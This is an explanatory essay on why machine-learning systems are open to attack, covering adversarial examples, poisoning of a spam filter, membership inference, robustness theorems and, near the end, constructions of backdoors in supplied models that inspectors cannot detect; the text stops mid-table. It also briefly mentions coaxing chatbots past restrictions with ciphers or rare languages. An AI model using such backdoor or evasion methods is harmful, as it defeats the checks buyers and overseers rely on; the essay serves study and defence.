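# Why machine-learning systems are open to attack and misuse: input sensitivity, data dependence, opacity and brittleness

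## How learned models differ from written software

Machine learning makes software from examples. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, such as opening an account if the password matches. In machine learning, a developer collects data, such as several hundred thousand emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate, and runs a program that works out a rule from them. Spam filters, image recognition, malware scanners and chatbots all depend on this method, which also exposes them to attacks that ordinary software does not face. The study of these attacks is called adversarial machine learning. Researchers showed how to evade learned spam filters as early as 2004. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports more than 11,000 papers on the subject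 between 2021 and July 2024.

### Models, training and loss

Training produces a model, a mathematical function that takes an input and returns an output. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) write it as h_θ(x) in *SoK*, an early survey of the field. The input, x, is a list of numbers, and θ is the set of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the function. A model can have a few parameters or hundreds of billions. A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "spam" and "not spam".

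Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit the examples. The developer picks a loss, a formula whose value is larger the further an output is from the right answer. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises or falls as that parameter increases. The training program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this over many examples. Afterwards the developer measures accuracy on test examples kept out of training and puts the model to use, usually with its parameters fixed. An attacker can use the same kind of calculation, with the parameters held fixed, to find which change to the input would raise the loss most.

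A language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Developers train it on enormous quantities of writing, and it produces answers, essays or computer code by making these predictions repeatedly. They usually train it further on example answers and human ratings, so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. An agent is a program that can act towards a goal. Many agents are now built around a language model. The program carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as opening a web page or running a command, and feeds the result back to the model as new input.

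### Four properties in one spam filter

A spam filter with only six parameters can illustrate the source of the problem. Five are weights for words: "free" (+2.0), "prize" (+1.5), "meeting" (−1.2), "regards" (−0.8) and "agenda" (−0.9). The sixth is a bias of −1.0, a constant included in every message's score. The filter adds the weights of the words it finds to the bias and blocks any message that scores above zero. "Free prize" scores 2.0 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 2.5, so the filter blocks it.

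Now the spammer adds "meeting", "regards" and "agenda" at the bottom. The score falls to 2.5 − 1.2 − 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.4 and the message reaches the inbox, although a human reader sees the same offer as before. This is an example of input sensitivity, which means that a small, well-chosen change to an input can greatly change a model's output. Researchers call an input deliberately altered to get a wrong answer an adversarial example. None of the three words would have been enough alone. An image gives an attacker many more small changes to combine because every pixel is an input, as Lohn points out in *Hacking AI* (2020). In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek studied filters that, like this toy filter, consisted of word weights and a threshold. They found that adding 30 words could get half of the blocked spam through if the attacker could send test messages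 first.

The next weakness is data dependence. A model's behaviour comes from its training data, so whoever alters the data can alter the model. Suppose the filter trains every week on newly marked mail, and a spammer gets messages containing only the word "meeting" marked as spam. A common way to train such a filter turns the score s into a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e^−s). The slope of the loss for the weight of any word in the message is then p − y, where y is 1 for mail marked as spam and 0 for the rest. Adding the weight of "meeting", −1.2, to the bias, −1.0, gives a score of −2.2, so p ≈ 0.10 and the slope is −0.90. With a step size of 0.5 and the bias held fixed for simplicity, the weight rises by 0.45 to −0.75. A second such message raises it to −0.32 and a third to +0.07. A colleague's note, "free for a meeting?", which was delivered when it scored −0.2, now scores about 1.07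 and is filtered out as spam.

Placing chosen material in training data in this way is called poisoning. An attacker can do it without breaking in, by sending mail that the victim will train on. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), made a widely used filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. Poisoning can also be harder to notice. If the spammer gets a batch of spam containing the odd word "zephyr" marked as legitimate, training may give that word a weight of −5. The filter then lets through any spam containing "zephyr" but treats other mail much as before. The planted behaviour is called a backdoor, and the pattern that sets it off is called the trigger.

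Because a model depends on its training data, it may also reveal that data. Suppose a company trains the filter on its own mail, and the name of an unannounced project, "Heron", gets a weight of −0.6. An outsider who can see scores submits "free prize" and then "free prize Heron", sees the score drop from 2.5 to 1.9, and learns that the name occurred in the company's mail. Membership inference is working out from a model's outputs whether an item was in its training data.

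With six parameters, a person could catch most of this. Five words can be present or absent in only 32 combinations, which can be checked by hand, and a weight of −5 on "zephyr" would stand out. The filters that Lowd and Meek studied had almost 290,000 features, too many to check in combination, but each weight still belonged to one feature, so a patient reader could go down the list. Reading the weights one by one doesn't work for a neural network, the kind of model behind modern image recognition and language models. A neural network passes numbers through many layers, so how one parameter affects the output depends on many others, and no parameter carries a label such as "meeting". This makes the model opaque, meaning that even its owners, who can see every parameter, cannot tell from the parameters what it will do on every input.

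Finally, a Spanish spammer writes "premio gratis". Neither word has a weight, so the score is just the bias, −1.0, and the message goes through, as does every other message in Spanish. Tests on English mail would not have revealed this failure. A model that is reliable on inputs like its training data can fail on other inputs, a property called distributional brittleness.

Papernot and colleagues give the formal reason. Training tries to minimise the expected loss, r(h) = E[l_h(x, y)], which is an average over inputs x and right answers y drawn from a distribution D, the source of the training examples. Test accuracy estimates much the same average. Inputs that hardly ever occur under D contribute hardly anything to it, so a model can be wrong on all of them and still get a nearly perfect test score. Relying on that score also assumes that inputs in use will come from D, and an attacker has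 every reason to supply inputs that do not. By this account, the polite spam and the Spanish spam get through for the same underlying reason. They still differ in that the polite spam is a few words away from a message that the filter blocks correctly, whereas the Spanish message has nothing in common with the training mail, so a defence against small changes may not help with unfamiliar material.

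### What attackers want and what access they have

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal. An integrity attack makes the model produce wrong outputs that the attacker has chosen. A privacy attack extracts training data or details of the model itself. An availability attack slows the system down or makes it unusable, as when a poisoned spam filter hides so much real mail that people switch it off. For models that generate text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on how the system is used. Achieving one goal can help an attacker achieve another. In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for policymakers from Harvard's Belfer Center, Comiter (2019) describes an attacker who makes a security camera raise the alarm at stray cats until the guards turn it off, after which a real intruder can walk in.

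Attackers differ in access as well as motive. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. One with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, as any customer can. Many attackers have something in between, such as knowledge of the model's design but not its parameters. Some can also write to the training data, the labels, the source code, or a web page that a language model will read later. Access to such a page matters because language models take in instructions and data through the same channel.

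Keeping a model's parameters secret gives only limited protection, because an input made to fool one model tends to fool others whose parameters the attacker has never seen. This is called transfer. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, uses full access to it to build an adversarial example, and sends that example to the real target. Lohn notes that an altered photograph has a good chance of making an unseen classifier err, but that getting a particular wrong answer is harder without access to the model.

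The person harmed may or may not be the one using the system. In misuse, the user is the attacker, such as someone who coaxes a chatbot into giving instructions that its developer meant to block, then applies them elsewhere. Other attacks use the system to harm innocent people around it. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who sends a client spam filled with the names of rival firms. The client's filter trains on the spam and starts to hide the rivals' bids, which harms both the client and the rivals. The severity of such harm depends on what surrounds the model, as CERT/CC, a US centre that catalogues software flaws, points out in a notice on misclassification. Lohn gives the example of a car whose camera mistakes a stop sign for a 45 mph limit sign. The car may still brake if its laser or radar detects crossing traffic.

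| Property | Attack that uses it | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Input sensitivity | Adversarial example, such as stickers on a stop sign | A car drives into a junction |
| Data dependence | Poisoning of a mail filter; membership inference on a medical model | Lost bids; exposure of a patient's illness |
| Opacity | Backdoor in a model from an outside supplier | The buyer deploys it without finding the trigger |
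| Distributional brittleness | Request to a chatbot in a cipher or a rare language | The chatbot gives out instructions that its developer tried to block |

### Whether these weaknesses are bugs

Comiter traced attacks on artificial intelligence to three characteristics of machine learning. Models rely on brittle statistical patterns that are easy to disrupt; they depend entirely on data, so corrupting the data corrupts the model; and the best-performing ones are black boxes, which makes them hard to audit. The first characteristic covers both input sensitivity and distributional brittleness. Comiter concluded that these weaknesses belong to the methods themselves, so developers cannot patch them as they would bugs in ordinary software. Comiter reasoned that a training set is finite while the alterations available to an attacker are endless, and that engineers cannot reliably repair what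 they cannot explain. Engineers may also be unable to tell an attack from ordinary poor performance.

NIST's 2025 statement is similar but more careful. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the new attacks to the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine-learning systems, which also inherit the threats that all software faces. They do not claim that repair is impossible, but they observe that the widely used algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that modern cryptography often has, and that developers adopt many defences because they seem to work.

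Machine-learning models are hard to patch in practice. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes the difficulties, drawing on full access to deployed Microsoft systems with millions of users. A web form can strip out characters that a database would run as commands, but a vision system has no comparable rule for rejecting invalid pictures, and a printed photograph of a stop sign looks much like a stop sign. Programmers test ordinary code piece by piece, but the smallest piece of a learned system they can test is the whole model. Replacing a model is also slow because other code depends on its outputs following the old pattern, so known holes can stay open for a long time. Yet the researchers call these difficulties "in many ways not unique to ML", because conventional software also has erratic bugs and code that nobody fully understands.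 They judged crude attacks more likely than finely computed ones. Their evidence is first-hand, but it comes from one company and includes no counts.

Others draw comparisons that fall somewhere in the middle. Lohn likens repairing these flaws to repairing hardware flaws, which is notoriously difficult, rather than to patching software. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) repeats Comiter's contrast, noting that over a decade of work on adversarial examples had brought little progress on robustness, but adds that conventional security also has a few long-lived, unpatchable flaws. Companies also differ in how they handle reports of flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors, found that some simply add AI products to their existing bug-reporting schemes, while others send such reports to a separate address.

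Comiter's claim is therefore more accurate for the flaws as a class than for each individual flaw. Developers can often fix a particular flaw by retraining, and Lowd and Meek found early signs that frequent retraining made the added-word trick less effective, but the spammer can then look for new words. The claim is too strong for leaks of training data, because a technique called differential privacy mathematically limits how much a model can reveal about any one record, though it usually makes the model less accurate.

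### Kinds of evidence

Researchers study these weaknesses in several ways, each suited to different questions. A proof establishes what must happen for every model that meets its assumptions, but does not apply to real systems that do not meet them. Experiments let researchers change one thing at a time, so they are the best guide to causes and to what an attack can achieve under stated conditions, but they cannot show how often anyone tries it. In contests, many people attack the same systems for prizes and find tricks that a single laboratory would miss, but only of the kinds the rules reward. Measurements of systems in public use show whether a weakness persists in products that people rely on, at least on the day of the test. Incident reports document real harm, but they cannot show how often attacks happen because they omit those that nobody notices or admits to. Surveys of practitioners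 show what the people running these systems worry about and do, which may differ a good deal from what attackers do.

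## Proofs about sensitivity to small input changes

Adding three ordinary words to a spam message worked because their small effects all pushed the score the same way. Theorists have tried to establish whether every model with many inputs must have this weakness or whether it comes from current training methods. A proof needs an exact definition of a "small" change, and two are common. A per-coordinate limit of ε lets the attacker change each number in the input by up to ε, for example 8/255 of the brightness range. A Euclidean limit restricts the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In an image with 150,528 numbers, changing every one by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 12.

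### The linear argument

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) begins with a linear score, w·x, which is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, like the spam filter's score. Adding a change η to x changes the score by w·η. If each coordinate can change by at most ε, an attacker raises the score most by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. The score then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

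Many image classifiers take colour images of 224×224 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. Suppose every weight has the same size, m, and only the signs differ. The worst change moves the score by εmn. Random noise that adds or subtracts ε at each coordinate by coin toss mostly cancels out, and typically moves the score by only about εm√n. The worst change therefore moves the score √n ≈ 388 times as far as typical random noise of the same size. A developer who tests such a model with random noise will almost never find the change that an attacker can calculate directly.

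Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of digits. With ε at a quarter of the brightness range, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. For a neural network, they replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss at the given input, which treats the network as linear near that input. This method, called the fast gradient sign method, made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. A similar network trained on digits with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% of the attacked digits. They attributed this vulnerability to designers building networks from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train.

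The argument shows how far a score can move, but not how far it must move to change the answer. Suppose someone enlarges an image by turning each pixel into a 2×2 block and copies the weights to match. The score and the worst change both grow fourfold, so the attacker gains nothing. Extra coordinates help the attacker only if ordinary scores grow more slowly than n. The step from linear models to deep networks is also in dispute. Many networks are made up of many linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its attacked version usually lie on different pieces, with more pieces between them than along a random direction. The arithmetic is still correct for linear models, but 388 is not a measurement of any deep network. A deep network, unlike a linear model, can represent a function that stays constant around each training example,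 as Goodfellow and colleagues themselves pointed out, but ordinary training does not require it to learn one.

### Concentration of measure

Another group of proofs requires no assumptions about the model and depends instead on the geometry of the input space. On a sphere in many dimensions, almost all of the surface lies close to the equator, however one draws the equator. As a result, nearly every point on the sphere is close to any region that covers a fair share of its surface. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

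In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied sensitivity to small input changes with an artificial task in 500 dimensions. Each point lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the model has to tell which. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet a gradient search that never left the inner sphere found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, the closest two among 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

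Their theorem explains how errors can be rare and still lie close to most inputs. If a model classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. Errors are farthest from the other points when they form a single round cap, but in high dimensions even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator. For n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 2.33/22.4 ≈ 0.10. For one error in ten million, a rate 100,000 times lower, the limit is about 0.23, only a little more than double.

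The theorem applies to every model, however it was trained, but only if the model makes some errors and the data are spread evenly over a sphere. A simpler network with unlimited training data learned the exact boundary in this task and had no adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues also checked MNIST, where images vary a great deal in a few directions and very little in the rest. They constructed a region that contained 1% of the digits but whose average distance from the digits was 6.59. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3. Better training could therefore make MNIST models much more robust without first making them more accurate.

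Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, obtained a result that applies even to a classifier with no errors. They considered the cube of all possible images, with every coordinate between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, where U = 1 means that its images spread evenly over the whole cube. Suppose the classifier gives this class's label to no more than half of the cube. Then a random image from the class is either misclassified already, or within Euclidean distance ε of an image with another label, with probability at least

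1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

The exponent here follows a later correction. For U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is over 99%. A distance of 1, spread evenly over 150,528 coordinates, changes each by 1/388 of the brightness range, which is less than one step in an ordinary 8-bit image file.

How much the formula guarantees depends on U. A class with U = 1 looks like television static, whereas photographs of cats occupy a tiny part of the cube and have a very large U. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) estimated the volume that image classes occupy. They fitted a box around each class in three image collections and wrote its volume as e^(−λn). For photographs of vegetable seeds at 96×96 pixels, λ averaged 2.91. The guarantee then applies only if the mean squared change per coordinate exceeds about 2.91/π ≈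 0.93, which is close to swapping black and white throughout the image. Real attacks on their models typically needed between 0.0001 and 0.000001. The classes may look more compact than they are, because the researchers used flips, crops and similar edits to expand a few hundred photographs per class to 30,000, but the change the guarantee requires is still thousands of times larger than what real attacks needed.

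The formula is also uninformative for the most common kind of budget. For changes of up to 8/255 per coordinate, it gives a negative probability even when U = 1. A larger number of pixels does not tighten the limit by itself. Shafahi and colleagues proved that if every pixel of MNIST becomes a block of identical pixels, the best possible classifier is exactly as robust as before, after adjusting for the larger scale. They concluded that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an "ill-posed" question, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

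### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

If robust classifiers may exist, they may still be expensive. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, put a price on them in parameters. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the distance that the input moved. When L = 1, moving the input by 0.01 moves the output by 0.01 at most. Fitting n examples takes about n parameters, just as solving n equations takes n unknowns. For n noisy examples in d dimensions and a model with p parameters, Bubeck and Sellke proved that

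L ≥ roughly √(nd/p),

leaving out constants and logarithms. Keeping L near 1 therefore takes about n·d parameters, d times as many as an unrestricted fit.

In outline, the proof starts with one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L and examples labelled +1 or −1 at random. If the input distribution has concentration of measure, a smooth function stays close to its average on almost all inputs, so it cannot equal +1 on a large share of them and −1 on another large share. For at least one of the two labels, the chance that the function fits an example is therefore only about e^(−d/L²). With plenty of examples of each label, the chance that it fits all n is about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit all n examples.

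MNIST has 60,000 training images of 28×28 = 784 pixels, so the law predicts that a robust model needs about n·d = 60,000 × 784 = 47,040,000 parameters. But in experiments that Bubeck and Sellke cite, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. The discrepancy probably arises because 784 is the wrong value for d. In the proof, d measures how tightly smooth functions cluster around their average on the actual data. Neighbouring pixels in a digit usually have similar values, so the images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts 0.9 to 9 million parameters, which is much closer to the experimental results. The prediction can therefore vary by a factor of about 50, from 0.9 million to 47 million, depending on a quantity that nobody knows how to measure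 well. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison "highly speculative". The same goes for their estimate that robust models for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters.

The law applies only when the model fits the training labels more closely than their noise allows, which means it has partly learned the noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training earlier avoids this. They also assume that the parameters are not astronomically large and that the data concentrate. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), by Wu, Huang and Zhang, shows how much the law depends on the last assumption. Without it, and with no limit on the parameters, the guaranteed minimum for the Lipschitz constant is of order n^(1/d). For MNIST that is 1.01, which is too low to rule out a robust model.

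Work from 2026 has strengthened the law without changing its main message. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the original conjecture behind it, up to one logarithmic factor, for two-layer networks whose units are piecewise linear. The result holds for weights of any size because each kink in the output limits how smooth the whole function can be, and kinks in different places cannot cancel. Bubeck and Sellke had already shown that three-layer networks with unlimited weights can break the law. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves the same rate under weaker concentration assumptions and for data in which each example depends on the one before. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the idea to classifiers, which have no useful Lipschitz constant because their outputs jump from one label to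 another.

All of these results are lower limits on what robustness requires, and meeting them does not guarantee robustness. Peter cites a 2023 analysis in which Bombari and colleagues studied two simplified kinds of network. One became smooth once it had about n·d parameters, while the other stayed sensitive at every size.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

Even with unlimited data and parameters, a developer might have to choose between accuracy and robustness. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues invented a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time, and d weak features are each drawn from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. With d = 900 and η = 0.1, a single weak feature has the same sign as y only 54%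 of the time, but the average of all 900 does 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for the highest accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker may change each feature by 2η = 0.2, a fifth of its natural variation. Shifting all the weak features by that amount against the true label makes them look exactly like those from the other class, while the strong feature hardly moves. By the theorem, any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy is right at most 19% of the time under this attack.

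The figure comes from matching attacked inputs to natural inputs that look the same. In 95% of cases the strong feature is right, and the attack makes the weak features disagree with it. The attacked input then looks just like a natural input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Such look-alikes make up 5% of natural inputs, and the classifier must get them wrong to get the matching attacked inputs right. A classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong on only 1% of all inputs, so it can be wrong on at most a fifth of the look-alikes. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of the 95%, or 19%. More data cannot raise this limit, because it comes from the task itself. The alternative is to use the strong feature alone, which gives 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

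The weak features add up as the coordinates do in the linear argument. They may also explain why attacks transfer between models, since any model trained on the same data will rely on the same weak features and be misled by the same shift. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) reports that standard image collections contain many such "non-robust features".

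In the invented task, the two classes overlap once the attacker has moved them, but this may not be true of real tasks. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) looked for such overlap in four image collections. In each, they found the closest pair of training images with different labels, measuring distance by the largest difference at any coordinate. An attacker who can change each coordinate by at most ε can make two images meet only if they are within 2ε of each other.

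| Image collection | Usual budget ε | Closest pair with different labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The gap is more than 2ε in every collection, after excluding a handful of duplicate or very noisy images from the last two. Yang and colleagues then proved that whenever classes are separated, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It assigns each input to the nearest class. If the classes are at least 2r apart, moving an input by less than r cannot bring it nearer to a wrong class.

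This answers the claim that the conflict is general, but it does not show how to build the classifier. Computing the distance to "all possible cats" requires knowing all possible cats, and a finite collection may miss the rare pairs that nearly coincide. Yang and colleagues' own networks still lost accuracy as they gained robustness. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy and 0% under attack, while their most robust network reached 84.7% and 52.3%. They blamed the training methods, which either failed to make the network smooth or made it smooth only around the training images. Tsipras and colleagues had already argued that even if a perfect classifier exists, today's models may get part of their accuracy from brittle features and will lose it when robust training removes those features.

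In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) propose training a network one layer at a time so that each class forms a compact cluster. They report a better balance between the two goals, but their main tests used only a one-step gradient attack and random noise on 28×28 greyscale images. Stronger attacks have broken many defences that passed similar tests.

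### Certificates for individual inputs

A developer can also prove robustness for one input at a time. Such a proof is called a certificate, and randomised smoothing is a widely used way to get one. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small shift of the original image barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it cannot alter the vote much. If a share q of the copies get the winning label, no change with a Euclidean length below σΦ⁻¹(q) can overturn the result. For σ = 0.5 and q = 99%, the safe distance is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. The guarantee covers every attack within that distance, including ones that nobody has invented, subject to a small chance of error because the system estimates q from a sample. However, changing all 150,528 coordinates by 8/255 covers a distance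 of about 12, far outside the guarantee. The certificate also covers only the label's stability, so the label itself may be wrong. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, certified some larger changes to MNIST digits by using the fact that the digits lie near flat, low-dimensional surfaces. Their method and randomised smoothing each covered some changes that the other missed.

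### Whether sensitivity is inevitable for images and text

People recognise a cat in a photograph after changes that make a neural network misclassify it. Pal and colleagues treat human vision as a classifier with very good, though imperfect, robustness, and ask what must be true of natural images for such a classifier to exist. They proved that if any classifier is robust to Euclidean changes of size ε with an error rate of at most δ, then at least one class has a fraction 1 − δ of its images inside a region whose volume shrinks like e^(−nε). This is the opposite of the even spread of images that gives the formula of Shafahi and colleagues its strength. The boxes that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured shrink at least that fast as resolution grows. Small volume doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could share the same region. Pal and colleagues proved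 that one does exist if the regions are also far enough apart.

For images, then, the theorems do not prove that sensitivity is inevitable when the changes are small enough that people still recognize the image correctly, and human vision is good evidence that it isn't. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, similarly concludes that concentration of measure probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

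Something else must explain why trained networks remain so sensitive. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that attacks get easier as resolution rises, even though the classes become more compact. At 64×64 pixels, attacks fooled their most robust model for the seed photographs on 90% of images with a mean squared change of 0.00067. At 400×400, the same design needed only a thirtieth of that change. They leave the cause open, but *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) offers a possible explanation. If images lie near a thin surface in a space with many more dimensions, training determines the network's answers on the surface but not beside it, and every added pixel gives the attacker another direction in which to leave the surface. This cannot fully explain the sensitivity, since Gilmer and colleagues found errors without leaving their sphere. The networks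 themselves may also be a cause. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that a common type of image network has adversarial examples when its parameters are random, and it cites similar proofs for trained networks with two layers.

These theorems apply less well to text, because a word cannot change by 1/388 of its range. The linear argument carries over most easily, as the spam filter showed. The nearest concentration result is a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues about changing a few coordinates by any amount. If a class is evenly spread, an attacker who may alter k of the n coordinates can change the label with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−k²/n), which is about 99% when n = 500 and k = 52. The same mathematics holds for a 500-word message if each word is drawn independently of the others, so altering about a tenth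 of the words would nearly always be enough. But a message of independently drawn words is gibberish, just as an evenly spread image is static, and real sentences occupy a tiny part of the space of possible word sequences.

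## Proofs about backdoors, corrupted data and memorisation

The theorems on input sensitivity concern honestly trained models. Training is expensive, so many organisations pay another company to do it, and they often cannot be sure it was done honestly. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that orders a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier. The supplier builds in a way to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and sells this service to applicants. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on past applications, but it is harder to determine whether any test could reveal the backdoor.

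### What "undetectable" means

An honest training procedure produces a classifier h that answers +1 or −1. The dishonest supplier uses a different procedure, which produces a classifier h′ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can take any input x and quickly find a nearby input x′ for which h′ gives the opposite answer. Goldwasser and colleagues call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the supplier's classifiers from honestly trained ones. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size.

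The definition has a weaker and a stronger form. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if inspectors who can only query the model cannot detect it, and white-box undetectable if even inspectors who have the parameters cannot. Both terms refer to the inspector's access, since the attacker built the model and knows everything about it.

### A backdoor that queries cannot find

The first construction uses digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update comes from them. The holder of a secret signing key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public verification key can check it. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

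Suppose the supplier is selling an image classifier, and each image consists of 150,528 numbers. The supplier reserves the last binary digit of 512 of those numbers for a signature and treats the rest of the image as the message. The supplier then adds a signature check to the honest classifier h to make a combined classifier h′. An ordinary photograph has an arbitrary pattern in the reserved digits, so the check fails and h′ returns the same answer as h. To use the backdoor, the supplier signs the rest of the image and writes the 512-digit signature into the reserved digits. The check then succeeds, and h′ returns whatever answer the supplier wants.

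About half of the 512 digits need to change, and each change shifts one brightness value by 1/255. The total change to the image is therefore a Euclidean distance of about √256/255 ≈ 0.06, while the usual budget of 8/255 per brightness value allows about 12.

An inspector who found even one input on which h and h′ differ would have found a valid signature without the signing key, so finding the backdoor by queries is at least as hard as forging a signature. With a typical scheme, forgery takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. An inspector who sent a million queries a second for a century would make about 3 × 10¹⁵ of them and have roughly a one in 10²³ chance of success. Because inputs on which h and h′ differ are so hard to find, the backdoor has no noticeable effect on accuracy.

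The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, and a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem, but almost all modern cryptography depends on them. The construction works for every kind of classifier, including future ones, and the supplier does not need the training data.

Seeing inputs that trigger this backdoor does not help anyone else make new ones, because each signature fits only one message. Retraining may also fail to remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can convert any neural network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same outputs but never changes under gradient descent. The converted network has enough redundancy that a small change to any single parameter leaves the output the same, so every slope of the loss is zero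 and gradient descent makes no updates.

The construction also limits what a buyer can learn from testing for robustness. If a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, a supplier could claim to use it but deliver a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example. The buyer could not distinguish this classifier from a robust one with any efficient series of queries.

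An inspector who has the model's parameters is better placed to find the backdoor, because the signature check is part of the model and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise it. The inspector might recognise the check and reject the model, but could not trigger the backdoor without the signing key.

### A backdoor that stays hidden from someone holding the parameters

For two narrower classes of model, the supplier can hide the backdoor even from that inspector. Both classes consist of networks with one hidden layer. That layer's parameters are random and fixed, and training sets only the output weights.

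In the first class, called random Fourier features, each hidden unit i has a random direction gᵢ, drawn from a bell curve, and a random offset bᵢ. The unit computes cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)). The classifier multiplies these values by the trained weights, adds them up and returns the sign of the total.

A cosine changes sign when its argument moves by half a turn, so the supplier picks a secret vector as the key and draws directions gᵢ for which each gᵢ·key is close to a whole number plus a half. Suppose two units have output weights 2 and 1, and gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.10 for the first and 0.30 for the second. Their cosines are 0.809 and −0.309, so the total is 1.309 and the answer is +1. Suppose adding the key to x then adds 3.5 to the first argument and −1.5 to the second. The cosines become −0.809 and 0.309, the total becomes −1.309 and the answer flips to −1. Adding the key flips the answer for any input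 and any output weights, including weights from a training method designed for robustness.

The backdoor stays hidden because the supplier's directions look like the random ones an honest supplier would use. Telling them apart would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, the problem of detecting that random-looking vectors line up with a hidden direction. Goldwasser and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that this is as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers have long assumed that no efficient algorithm can do this for every lattice.

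The supplier tampers only with the random numbers. A bank could specify the training data and the algorithm, demand a proof that the supplier ran every step correctly, and still receive a backdoored classifier. To prevent this, the bank would have to supply the random numbers itself or verify how the supplier generated them. This works only if the bank knows which algorithm it wants, and many customers pay a supplier for that expertise.

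The second class uses ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The proof for this class assumes that the planted clique problem is hard, meaning that nobody can efficiently tell a random network from one in which someone has hidden a group whose members are all linked to one another.

| | Signature backdoor | Random Fourier features | Random ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
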